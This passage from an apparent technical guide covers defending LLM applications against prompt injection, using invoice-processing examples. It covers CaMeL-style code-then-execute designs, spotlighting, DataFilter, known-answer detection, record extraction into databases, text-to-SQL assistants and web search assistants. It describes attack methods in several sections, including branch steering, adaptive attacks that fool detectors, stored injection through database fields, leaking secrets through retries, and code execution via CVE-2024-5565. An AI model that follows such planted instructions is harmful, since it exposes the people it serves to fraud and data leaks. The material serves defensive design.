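In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a program instead of a list of steps. It does so before anything reads the files, and the program can call a quarantined model wherever it needs one. For the invoices it might look like this:

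```
lines, attachments = [], []
for file in search_files(folder="Incoming", month="this month"):
    if ask_model("Is this an invoice?", file) == "yes":
        attachments.append(file)
        lines.append(ask_model("What is it for?", file))
send_email("accounting@company.example", lines, attachments)
```

A program can contain loops and conditions, so it can handle varying numbers of invoices. The files can affect which branch it takes and what the e-mail says, but they can't add a branch or a tool. How much damage a malicious file can do depends on how the program is written. This one gives the quarantined model one file at a time, so a malicious file can spoil only its own line of the summary. A program that passed all the files to a single call would also follow the pattern, but it would let one file rewrite the whole summary.

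The drawback is that the model has to write working code for data it hasn't seen. It needs exact descriptions of what each tool returns, and its code has to handle whatever might go wrong.

Context minimisation addresses text planted in the request itself, which the other patterns mostly don't cover. The clerk might paste in a supplier's e-mail and ask the assistant to send the invoices mentioned in it to accounting. A model first turns the request into a database query, say for a supplier and a month. The application then deletes the request, including the pasted e-mail, from the model's context (all the text it is given). When the model writes the covering note, its context contains only the query and the results, so the supplier's text can't control what the note says.

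The pasted text can still distort the query so that it returns the wrong invoices. If the intermediate step produces a free-text summary instead of a query with fixed fields, the summary may also include an instruction from the pasted text. Because the model no longer receives the clerk's own words, a remark such as "keep it short" has no effect unless the developer has made a field for it.

### CaMeL, the fullest form of code-then-execute

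Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts: a privileged model that writes a plan from the user's request, a quarantined model that processes untrusted data without tools, and a custom interpreter that runs the plan. The interpreter, which CaMeL adds to the basic pattern, records where every value came from and checks a security policy before each tool call.

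In the invoice program, each line of the summary would carry a label showing which file it came from and who may read that file. When the program reaches `send_email`, the interpreter checks the labels against the recipient. Accounting may read invoices, so the mail goes out. If the program had taken the address from one of the files, or had mixed a confidential contract into the summary, a suitable policy would stop the call. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) names the two kinds of protection. Control-flow integrity, which the fixed program provides, means that untrusted text can't change which calls the program makes or under what conditions. CaMeL relies on its policies for data-flow security, which means that untrusted text can't manipulate the values inside those calls.

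Three teams have rerun CaMeL on tests without attacks, which show how much the design lowers the success rate on ordinary tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) switched the policies off, so its results measure the effect of the fixed program alone. It used 112 industrial maintenance tasks that a coordinating agent shares out among four specialists. The success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

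Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how the policies affected task completion. They used the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a common benchmark in which agents work with simulated mail, files, bank accounts and bookings. Without policies, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks using one model and 71% using another. With policies, it completed 37.5% using either model. There were only 16 tasks, each run three times, so the margins of error are wide, but a drop this large is probably not due to chance.

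In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran all of AgentDojo on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. An undefended agent completed 61.9% of tasks and CaMeL completed 30.9%. They let CaMeL retry a failed program three times instead of ten, and they put its original score at about 35%.

Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined came from committing to a program too early. Sometimes the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result. In other cases, a tool couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for different dates, and the program continued anyway. If an invoice assistant with this flaw couldn't find March's invoices, it would send accounting February's without pointing out the mismatch.

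Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL's protection. Its labels can miss a secret's indirect influence on a variable. If a secret determines whether the program changes a public variable, and the program doesn't change it, the variable is still labeled public even though its value now reveals the secret. The retry mechanism also sits outside the interpreter, and repeated attempts can leak a secret bit by bit through whether a policy blocks each one.

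A stranger failure occurred with the policies off, when the agent's task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran, so fixing the program in advance, as the pattern requires, gave no protection.

### Successors from 2026

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that closes the two leaks, and wrote machine-checked proofs of its interpreter's guarantees. Randori runs its program on made-up data until the program works, then runs it on the real data, so it does not need to retry with secrets in view. The program can also "endorse" untrusted data, which means declaring in advance that a sensitive call may use it. With GPT-5.2 and enforcement always on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice CaMeL's rate with policies.

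Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In the two that succeeded, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. The agent followed the user's instruction and made the attacker's payment. This is data injection, an ordinary kind of fraud against an invoice assistant. Without endorsement, the system blocks both the attack and the legitimate payment.

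Another successor extends the design to systems with several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL agents that are safe individually can be unsafe when they work together. A coordinating agent included a summary of database records in its message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instructions and followed a command planted in the database. To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues proposed multi-CaMeL, which gives agents separate channels for instructions and data and keeps the data hidden from the receiving agent's privileged model.

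Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plans needed about 40 branches instead of four, because the planner has to allow for every window that might appear. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. They were also vulnerable to what the paper calls branch steering, in which an attacker tricks the agent into taking a branch that is already in the plan. For instance, if the plan has a step for closing cookie notices, an attacker can get the agent to click on an advertisement that looks like one.

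The best result so far comes from web agents. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, present Baya, which completed 77.8% of 581 web tasks. A ReAct agent with access to the sites' programming interfaces completed 66.7%, and one with only a browser completed 55.1%. None of the attacks in a separate security test took control of Baya. So using a fixed program doesn't have to reduce the number of tasks completed, and may even increase it, if the model has exact documentation of what each tool does. Chow and colleagues wrote that documentation by hand for every site and filled gaps in the interfaces themselves. Baya was slower, taking about five and a half minutes per task, compared with about a minute and a half for the agent with interface access and one minute for the browser-only agent.

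### Safer models and cleaner input

The alternative is to keep the application's structure and make the model, or the text it reads, less dangerous. There are four main ways to do this, and none is guaranteed to work.

The easiest defenses take minutes to add. A developer can put delimiters around the untrusted text and tell the model to ignore instructions inside them (a form of spotlighting), or repeat the user's request after the text. In tests on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, delimiters reduced the success rate of one strong attack only from 42% to 32%, and repeating the request reduced it to 22% (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*).

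A model's developer can also train it to treat marked text differently. StruQ, the method with the reserved separator, plants extra instructions in the data of some training examples. SecAlign, a later method from several of the same researchers, shows the model a good and a bad response to the same attack and trains it to prefer the good one. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which Chen and colleagues regard as a generalisation of StruQ, applies the same idea to more than two roles. When done well, this training barely reduces the model's usefulness. But it requires access to the model's parameters, so a company that rents a model from OpenAI or Google has to rely on the training the model already has.

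Cleaning the data first works with any model. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, DataFilter, to copy a text without any planted instructions. It reads the user's request along with the data and removes only instructions that don't belong to the task, because some commands are needed. An accounting department, for example, needs to see "Please pay within 30 days" on an invoice. Averaged over several benchmarks, DataFilter reduced attack success from over 40% to about 2%, and reduced usefulness by about 1%. Wang and colleagues did not test attacks that a computer optimises against the defence, and they concede that the most sophisticated ones may get through. A false account number would also get through, because it isn't an instruction.

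The fourth way is to have another model inspect the text and reject anything suspicious. One such method, known-answer detection, relies on a model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads. The detector receives an instruction to repeat a secret code, followed by the untrusted text. If it returns the code, the application treats the text as clean. Otherwise, the detector has presumably followed an instruction in the text, and the application rejects the text. DataSentinel refined this method by training the detector to be especially easy to distract, and reported near-perfect accuracy.

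Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* that training can't make the scheme sound. The test instruction and the untrusted text sit in the same input, so an instruction planted in the text can direct the detector to the code. The scheme also relies on the detector obeying planted instructions, so an attacker who knows about the test can influence its outcome. The paper's adaptive attack cut the detection rate to 1.5% in the worst case, and DataSentinel's extra training made the problem worse.

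The argument applies to known-answer detection, not to every detector. An ordinary classifier labels a text as clean or suspicious without having to obey it. But Wang and colleagues found that the detectors they tried either missed many attacks or rejected too much harmless text. DataSentinel did poorly even without an adaptive attacker, letting through 37% of attacks, compared with the 42% that succeeded against an undefended agent.

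### Guarantees or falling attack rates

People who design systems and people who train models draw different conclusions from this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call improvements to models and detectors "inherently brittle", and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes much the same view. In this view, a low average failure rate gives little assurance against an attacker who can keep trying, so the software itself must make the harmful call impossible.

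Model developers can point to how quickly attacks have become less effective. Of the 949 attacks that Peters-Gill and colleagues ran on undefended agents, 36% succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Developers could argue that if this trend continues, there is little reason to accept a design that loses 13 tasks in every hundred.

One reason is that these rates depend heavily on the test. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero may reflect the attacks in their benchmark, and cite a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt succeeded against every leading model. Hu and colleagues planted instructions in bug reports and found that an undefended agent using GPT-5.2, an earlier but not weak model, carried them out 97% of the time, though on a different task. A low rate can also reflect a model's lack of ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash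 Lite fell for only 2% of the attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, but it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out an attacker's task either.

Reports of zero successful attacks on restrictive designs also cover less than they seem to. Chow and colleagues exclude "outcome manipulation", where planted text gets an agent to buy a counterfeit instead of the real product without adding any action. A fixed program can't prevent this, but a model that is harder to fool might. The two approaches therefore protect against partly different harms. Where possible, developers should combine a restrictive design for actions that must never happen with the most resistant model available for the reading that any design has to leave to a model.

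Hu and colleagues' Twin Agent deliberately combines them. One agent reads the untrusted text and sends short hints, of 100 or 200 characters, to a second agent that has the tools. The idea is that a good hint fits within that limit, while a successful attack on a strong model needs more text. On AgentDojo, it completed as many tasks as an undefended agent, and almost no attacks succeeded. In a bug-fixing test, an attack designed around the defence succeeded in 11 of 232 cases, or about one in 20. That is a good rate, but a company that can't tolerate it needs something stricter.

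### Matching the pattern to the task

Chow and colleagues sort tasks by how much they depend on untrusted text. Some tasks need only ordinary code once the program is written. Others have steps that are known beforehand but need a model to interpret text along the way. In a third group, the text determines the steps. They cite an analysis of WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, that put 81% of the tasks in the first group, 19% in the second and none in the third. Real offices surely have some tasks of the third kind, but judging by these figures, many jobs people give to an agent that chooses its own steps probably don't need one.

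The table gives a starting point for the first two groups, with examples from the same accounts office. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, since no single pattern is likely to cover every threat.

| What the task needs | Example | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A known action and no reading | Send the March folder to accounting | Action-selector |
| A narrow verdict on each of many documents | Find the invoices among 500 scans | Map-reduce |
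| A few known steps and a fixed recipient | Send the head of accounting today's schedule | Plan-then-execute |
| Free text from strangers, and tools that could do damage | Describe each invoice and file the description | Dual LLM |
| Loops, conditions, or data that only some people may see | Send each department its own invoices | Code-then-execute, with policies like CaMeL's |
| A reply to someone who may be hostile or may have pasted in outside text | Answer a supplier's question about a payment | Context minimisation, added to another pattern |

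The task "Deal with whatever the suppliers' e-mails ask for" belongs to the third group, and no pattern makes it safe as it stands. A person can approve each action, or the developer can narrow the task. For example, a quarantined model could read each e-mail and return one of three values: confirm a delivery date, resend a purchase order, or pass the message to a person. Ordinary code would then carry out the choice, using contact details the company already has on file. Brandt Paper would get its confirmation by Friday. Any stranger who can pass as a supplier could also trigger the first two actions, so the list should contain only actions the company would let a stranger trigger.

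## Extracting records from text into a database

Reducing a supplier's e-mail to one of three permitted values is a simple case of record extraction. A full extractor fills a dozen fields, or several hundred, from thousands of documents. Most errors in the resulting rows will be accidental, so a builder needs to know how extraction works and how often it fails even when nobody attacks it.

Suppose Brandt Paper sends an invoice, and the accounts office wants a record with 12 fields:

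```
supplier: Brandt Paper       currency: GBP
invoice_number: BP-2291      line_1: 120.00
order_number: PO-7715        line_2: 80.00
invoice_date: 2026-03-31     line_3: 45.50
due_date: 2026-04-30         tax: 49.10
bank_account: ending 4417    total: 294.60
```

### From document to database row

The application first converts the document to text. A PDF made on a computer usually contains text that software can copy out, while a scan needs optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of letters into text. Later steps can't recover text lost in this conversion. Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, found that their converter missed text in margins, images and graphics. Layout also affected accuracy. Of the values that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro extracted, 87% were right for an invoice design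 with clear tables and 78% for one with several dense columns.

Next, the developer gives each field a name, a type and a description that covers ambiguous cases, and decides whether it may stay empty. An electricity invoice can show one customer name on the letter and another in the contract, so Gómez and Sánchez gave each its own field. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) turned 300,720 hospital discharge summaries into tables. They designed the fields with doctors and avoided very specific ones that would have stayed empty in most records.

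A field for the original source of each value is easy to forget, but without it, one measurement quoted in ten papers would look like ten measurements. In *LitCurate*, Shakya, Samuels and colleagues (2026) built a database of mineral properties with 1,334 entries from 205 papers, and 742 of those entries were figures that a paper had quoted from earlier work.

The prompt then combines an instruction, the field descriptions and the document. Including examples of correctly filled records helps a lot. Without examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro found 76% of the values in Gómez and Sánchez's invoices. With three examples, it found 99% of the values in three layouts that the examples did not cover. Changing the model's randomness settings made a difference of less than one percentage point.

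The developer can also prompt the model to copy, word for word, the passage that supports each value. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for contracts. Ordinary code can then check that the passage occurs in the document, which takes almost no computation and exposes some invented values.

While the model writes, software can constrain its output to the schema. Ordinary code then checks whether the dates and currency code are real and whether the amounts add up. If a check fails, the application can prompt the model again, as Schwethelm and colleagues' pipeline does, or send the record to a person, who sees the document and the extracted fields side by side. In the invoice system that *MADP* (2026) describes, this review takes about 45 seconds per flagged document, compared with 120 seconds to process an invoice entirely by hand.

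Finally, ordinary code writes the row to the database. It should use a parameterised query, so that the database can't run a value as a command, and store a pointer to the source passage with each value. Shakya and colleagues also keep the model's name, the schema version, the time and the validation result. If a model turns out to misread one supplier's dates, the office can find the affected rows and extract them again.

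Some fields don't need a model. Schwethelm and colleagues used fixed rules for simple sections of the summaries, such as the patient's sex, and a model where the rules failed or the text was too complex. The whole job cost €1,895, or about 0.6 cents per summary. Rules also have a security advantage, because a pattern-matching rule can't follow an instruction planted in the text.

### Constrained decoding

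At each step, a model gives every token it knows a probability, and software picks one. Constrained decoding restricts that choice. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, explain that the provider first compiles the schema into a grammar, for instance a finite-state automaton, which specifies the tokens that may come next at each point in the output. The software then rules out every token that would break the schema. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens and *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, the new probability is

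*p′*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*u*), summing over all *u* in *A*

for an allowed token, and zero for any other.

This guarantees the form of a completed record, but it can turn a sensible answer into a false one. Suppose the schema requires a delivery day and permits only the seven days of the week, but a letter doesn't include one. The model might give "not stated" a probability of 0.6, "Tuesday" 0.3 and "Thursday" 0.1 (treating each as one token). The software removes "not stated" and rescales the other two, so the probability of "Tuesday" rises to 0.75. The database then receives a valid day that wasn't in the letter. The developer can prevent this by including "not stated" among the permitted values.

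Even with a good schema, several values usually fit and the model may choose the wrong one. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) shows errors of this kind in constrained output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how enforcing a schema affects tool calls. For Llama and Mistral models whose output was already in the right format, it changed accuracy by 0.0 points. For a smaller Qwen model, it raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5.

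Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, found the same gap across 21 models. Nearly all the output fitted the schema, but the best model got only 83.0% of values exactly right on text, 67.2% on text taken from scanned pages and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. In one example, a model listed someone's occupation as "American country music artist" when the source supported only "country music artist". The true error rate is probably lower than these figures suggest, because the test gives no credit for "United States" where the answer is "American", and most models ran with their reasoning switched off. Even so, a schema check would pass wrong values as well as correct ones.

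Extraction can also fail when the schema is large. Ferguson and colleagues gave six models from late 2025 a schema with 369 fields for company financial reports, and none produced a valid record. Switching on the providers' structured output modes lowered the share of valid records across all the study's documents from 51% to 37%, mainly because the providers rejected some schemas, including a CV schema with only 31 fields. With these modes on, accuracy fell from 87% to 70% for GPT-5 on credit agreements but rose from 6% to 51% for GPT-5.2 on research papers. Providers may have raised their limits since then, but a developer should still test the actual schema and split a very large one into several calls.

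### How accurate extraction is

Researchers usually report precision, the share of extracted values that are correct, and recall, the share of the values in the document that the extractor finds. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026), a review of work in materials science, reports that some of the best systems score between the high 80s and mid-90s percent on both. The review describes low precision as the worse problem, because a wrong entry goes unnoticed until someone checks it independently.

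Two studies from 2026 compare the output of recent models with records that experts labelled by hand. In Shakya and colleagues' study, a mineral physicist labelled 220 records of six fields each in 50 papers, and a second expert audited the labels. In Lincoln and colleagues' study, at least two lawyers reviewed each of 24 public contracts and produced 508 labels for 26 kinds of field.

| Study | Model | Precision | Recall |
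|---|---|---|---|
| Shakya and colleagues (papers) | Claude Fable 5 | 95.9% | 99.4% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96.6% | 94.0% |
| Lincoln and colleagues (contracts) | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.3% | 86.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 86.2% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 68.6% | 90.2% |

The figures for papers overstate the models' performance because they cover only the records that each model found. Claude Fable 5 missed 11% of the records. GPT-5.6 Sol missed fewer than 5%, but produced about 52 records that matched nothing in the experts' set.

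The figures for contracts may understate the models' accuracy, because the scoring did not convert dates or amounts to a common format, and a contract's name or governing law had to match the label exactly. Lincoln and colleagues work for Onit, whose own model came first in the comparison, with 81.2% precision and 87.4% recall. Onit had trained that model on tens of thousands of labels in the required format, whereas the other models received no examples.

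Accuracy in extracting data from medical notes varies with the task. In Schwethelm and colleagues' study, three doctors compared extracted items with the source text and judged between 92.2% (test results) and 99.8% (allergies) of them correct. The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which are small and cheap models.

Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, got a worse result from hospital records made up of many separate documents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the older Haiku 3.5 for easier questions, to answer 4,214 registry questions about 25 heart patients. For most questions, the models received only the types of document that trained staff had chosen as relevant. Two trained people answered the same questions independently and agreed about 98% of the time. The models' answers matched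 the agreed answers 89.6% of the time. Accuracy was 96% on whether a patient had received a drug or had a particular complication, but 62% on when something happened. The models got the time of arrival right for only five of the 25 patients, because the triage note, the ambulance handover and the nurse's intake form may each record a different time.

Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the documents. A discharge summary is one text with a fairly regular structure, while the answer to a registry question may be scattered over dozens of notes. The checking method may also matter, because the doctors in Schwethelm and colleagues' study saw the model's answer as they judged it, which makes a plausible mistake easier to accept, while the reviewers in Matheson and colleagues' study answered before seeing any output. The second study was also run by Carta Healthcare, which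 employs people to do this work by hand and so had some interest in the humans doing well.

Models are improving quickly on the simplest tasks. On one benchmark for extracting a single property of materials, GPT-4 reached 90.8% precision and 87.7% recall. *Material Database Agent* (2026) reran the benchmark with Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 99.2% precision and 100% recall.

Models still fill in fields that should stay empty. Shakya and colleagues lowered a model's recall for wrong or missing values, and its precision only for values it supplied where the experts had left a blank. In their results, Claude Fable 5 wrongly filled a blank about seven times as often as it got a stated value wrong or left it out. Matheson and colleagues told their models to decline when unsure, but the models declined only 1% of the time and answered the hardest questions wrongly instead.

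### From correct fields to correct records

Accuracy per field makes a database sound better than it is, because one wrong field can spoil a record. Suppose each of the 12 fields in the Brandt Paper invoice is right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole record is right is

0.98¹² ≈ 0.785

so about 2,150 of every 10,000 records contain at least one error.

The estimate of 2,150 records with an error depends on the assumption that errors are independent. About 2,400 of the 120,000 fields will be wrong either way. If no two of them were in the same record, 2,400 records would have an error, and if every bad scan spoiled all 12 fields at once, only 200 would. Real errors cluster somewhat, so 2,150 is probably too high, but hardly by a factor of ten. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, an evaluation in health economics,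 AI-assisted extraction was right for 72.9% of items on average, and no study's record was entirely correct.

Checking the document's figures against each other catches some of these errors. In the example, the three lines add up to 245.50, and adding tax of 49.10 gives the stated total of 294.60. If the model reads the second line as 30.00 instead of 80.00, the sum is 50.00 short and the application flags the record. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026), which tested models on 10,656 real receipts, reports that models trained in the standard way often produce line items that don't sum to the total.

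The check covers only five of the 12 fields. At 98% accuracy, about 960 of the 10,000 records would have an error in at least one amount, and the check would flag nearly all of them, because two errors rarely cancel out. A person could review the flagged records in 12 hours at 45 seconds each, compared with 333 hours to process all 10,000 by hand. About 1,190 other records would pass the check with correct amounts but an error elsewhere, such as in the due date or the bank account. Additional checks can catch some of these errors. *MADP* also tests whether the invoice date precedes the due date and whether the tax rate is legal, and the office could look up the order number in its own records.

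It would help if the model could flag its own doubtful answers. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, a study from the Singaporean bank OCBC, tested this on invoices and advertising order forms. When they paired a random correct value with a random incorrect one, the model had stated more confidence in the correct one in 55% to 74% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the model five times and counting how often its answers agreed worked no better, because the model often repeats the same wrong value.

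They raised the figure to between 91% and 99% by combining evidence other than the model's confidence: whether the print was legible, whether the value appeared where it does in similar documents, whether it passed checks like the ones above, and whether a second model gave the same value. With a target of at most 10% errors among accepted fields, the system could approve 49–72% of fields without review, compared with at most 7% when it relied on the model's confidence.

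That is a big improvement, but a 10% error rate is far too high for payments. If all 12 fields of an invoice were accepted at that error rate, the whole record would be right only 28% of the time. An office that pays invoices automatically would have to set a much stricter target and send more invoices to a person.

### False values and stored instructions

A hostile document can do harm even if the extractor reads it perfectly. Suppose a criminal sends an invoice in Brandt Paper's name with a different bank account. This is data injection, and the extractor reports exactly what the page shows. The forger can also make the amounts add up. In *MADP*, the system raises its confidence in the checked fields to near certainty when the sums agree. That is a reasonable check for reading errors, but it doesn't verify who sent the invoice. Jin and colleagues' layout check would not help either if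 the forger copied a genuine invoice, and their error guarantee assumes that new documents resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

The defence is to compare the record with something the sender does not control. The office can take the bank account from its own supplier list and, if the record shows a different one, phone Brandt Paper on a number it already has. It can compare the amounts with the original order. Running OCR on the page as a person would see it and comparing the result with the copied text should reveal any hidden text in the PDF.

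A document can also contain a planted instruction, such as one that makes the model report a different total. If the application processes each document in a separate call and the model has no tools, the damage is limited to that document's record. But a text field can carry the instruction into the database for another model to read, as when the "notes" field let an instruction in a letter reach the company's contracts. This is called stored injection, and the database makes it worse in several ways.

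Once an instruction planted in a supplier's letter has been copied into a database, it looks to a model like part of a company record rather than text from outside. It can remain there for months before a model with more access reads it, and it can reach every application that uses the table. A single query may also return it alongside confidential rows, which it could direct the model to leak. In a test of cooperating agents by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent followed a command that had come from a database record, which shows that the last step of such an attack can work.

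Filtering incoming text can reduce the risk but can't remove it. It is more reliable to mark each column that holds outside text as untrusted and let only a quarantined model read those columns. If someone discovers a malicious letter, the office can also use the source pointers to find and delete every value that came from it, provided that later applications recorded where they copied their text from.

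### Which fields are safest

Numbers, dates and fixed categories are the safest fields to store, because none of them has room for an instruction. This holds only if the software enforces the type. A "supplier" field can hold a whole paragraph unless the application matches it against a list of known suppliers. An invoice number needs a length limit and a permitted pattern for the same reason.

Numbers are generally extracted accurately, but dates are less reliable. In Shakya and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5 missed almost none of the mineral measurements in the records it found. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of documents with fixed templates, all five commercial systems did worst on the date, with F1 scores between 0.47 and 0.79 (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1). The study recommends a fixed date format and a check that the date falls within a plausible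 range.

Accuracy varies most for fields whose value is a category. Matheson and colleagues' models were right every time about whether a patient had high blood pressure, but chose the right reason for the patient's visit to the catheter laboratory in only 12% of cases, although both questions had a fixed list of answers. High blood pressure is usually written down somewhere in the record, while finding the reason for the visit requires combining symptoms, test results and the doctor's account. On contracts, Onit's model similarly scored 0.98 for the governing law, which a contract normally states in one sentence, and 0.46 for how often payments fall due. A developer can therefore expect good accuracy where the document states the value once and clearly, whatever the type of value.

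Free text makes both accuracy and security harder to achieve. Ordinary code can't add it up or compare it with a range, and two careful people would summarise the same passage differently, so even measuring accuracy is hard. *HUGO-CS* (2026), which extracted experiments on metal coatings from papers, found that the model often filled descriptive fields that human labellers left empty with summaries of information already in other fields.

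An application can often do without a free-text field. If the accounts office uses "notes" mainly to record disputes and late deliveries, a category field with the values "dispute", "late delivery" and "other" is enough, with a pointer to the letter for anyone who wants the details. Where people need the narrative, the application can copy the original passage instead of having a model rewrite it. Schwethelm and colleagues did this for three sections of the discharge summaries, including the history of the patient's illness. Copying prevents the model from inventing details, but it preserves any planted instruction word for word, so the application still has to treat the column as untrusted.

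### Assistants that write their own database queries

Once the records are in a database, people want to ask questions about them in plain language. A common kind of assistant translates the question into SQL, runs the query and explains the result. This brings back the risk of SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent it by keeping a visitor's input out of the command, but here the model writes the command, so anyone who can influence the model can influence the query.

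Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use such an assistant as one of their case studies. It can query several databases, write Python code to analyse the results and draw charts, and repeat both steps until it rates the answer good enough. A user might ask how salaries are distributed in one department. An attacker who controls the question or some of the database contents may try to read, change or destroy data, run code on the server or waste its resources. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider four designs.

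In the most basic design, the assistant has complete access to the database and can run any code. Anyone can get an analysis without knowing SQL or Python, but an attacker who puts an instruction in the question or in a database row can misuse everything the assistant can do. The only protection is filters at various points, and many of these are models that the attacker can also fool.

Another design has the model write the query and the analysis code without seeing the data. Suppose a manager asks which suppliers sent the most invoices in March. The model writes the SQL and the code for a chart, and ordinary software runs them and displays the result. An instruction planted in the "notes" column can't influence the model, because the model never reads it. However, the assistant can't check whether the result answers the question and try again if it doesn't. It also can't summarise the notes,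 which would require a quarantined model. An instruction planted in the question could still influence the model, because the model has to read the question.

The next design runs the Python code in a sandbox with only the network connections it needs. The application stays just as useful, and harmful code can't reach the company's other systems, though it can still put confidential data into the chart. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues see less need to isolate the SQL queries, since SQL can do less than Python and databases have their own access controls. That depends on someone setting those controls properly, because a SQL query can delete a table.

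The remaining options are to have the user approve each step or to have filters inspect everything that enters or leaves the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider constant approval impractical because the number of approval requests grows with every question and retry. Filters miss some attacks and block some legitimate questions.

These designs work best together, as a 2024 vulnerability in the Python library Vanna shows. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite it, as CVE-2024-5565, in discussing code execution. Vanna turns questions into SQL and, by default, has a model write code to chart the results. It ran that code directly, so someone who could submit a question could get the model to write different code, which then ran on the server. Hiding the database contents from the model would not have stopped the attack, which came in through the question, but a sandbox would have contained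 the damage.

A similar flaw affected the database itself in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) lists it as CVE-2024-8309. One LangChain component used a model to write queries for a graph database, and a manipulated request could make it read, change or delete data. A Python sandbox does not address this, but a restricted database account does. The accounts office could use a read-only account that gives access only to the tables and columns the person asking may see and limits how long a query may run. The database then rejects a harmful query regardless of whose text led the model to write it.

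## Answering questions from web search

A company can decide what goes into its own database and which tables an assistant may read. It has no such control over the web, where a search assistant finds its material. Suppose the accounts office asks one which document scanner to buy for invoices. Products differ in the details, but the work usually takes six steps:

1. The model rewrites the question as one or more search queries, such as "document scanner small office review".
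2. A search engine returns a ranked list of addresses, with titles and short extracts.
3. The model picks the most promising results, and ordinary code fetches those pages.
4. Code splits the pages into passages and keeps the ones that best match the question.
5. The model writes an answer from those passages.
6. The model, or a separate program, attaches citations to the statements in the answer.

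Outsiders have some influence over every step but the first. A scanner manufacturer can get its page into the results through search engine optimisation (SEO), which means changing a page to make it rank higher. The language model is more likely to open the page if its title promises a comparison of ten scanners, and a passage that repeats the wording of a common question is more likely to be kept in step 4. In step 5 the model reads the outsider's text, which may contain an instruction, and in step 6 a page may be cited for a claim it doesn't contain. Many assistants return to the first step and search again after reading some pages, and those pages can affect the new queries.

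*From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of how brands appear in AI search, warns against treating an assistant's citations as a complete record of what it read, because assistants also visit pages they don't cite. An uncited page can change an answer without the user being able to tell, so a builder should log every page the application opens.

### The main products

Google's AI Overviews, the most widely used search assistant, are summaries that appear above the ordinary search results without people having to choose them. They have 2.5 billion monthly users, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026). For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all the searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

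ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity, Claude and Grok also search the web to answer questions. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, though many of their conversations involve no search.

These products draw on different parts of the web. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit of 11,500 queries that compared the sources used by three Google products, Search, AI Overviews and Gemini. On average, any two of them had less than a fifth of their combined sources in common. Someone whose page appears in one assistant's answers may therefore not reach users of the others.

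### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall and citation precision measure how well an answer's citations support it. Recall is the share of the answer's statements that their cited sources fully support. Precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) traces both measures to an audit by Nelson Liu and colleagues.

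Suppose the assistant recommends an invented scanner, the Alba 20, in five sentences, and cites four pages, A to D:

| Sentence in the answer | Cited pages | What the pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| The Alba 20 scans 40 pages a minute. | A, B | Both give this speed |
| Its feeder holds 50 sheets. | A | A gives this number |
| It is the quietest scanner in its class. | C | C calls it quiet but doesn't compare it with others |
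| It costs £310. | None | |
| It has a three-year guarantee. | B, D | Both give this period |

The sources fully support three of the five sentences, and five of the six citations support their sentence:

citation recall = 3/5 = 60%

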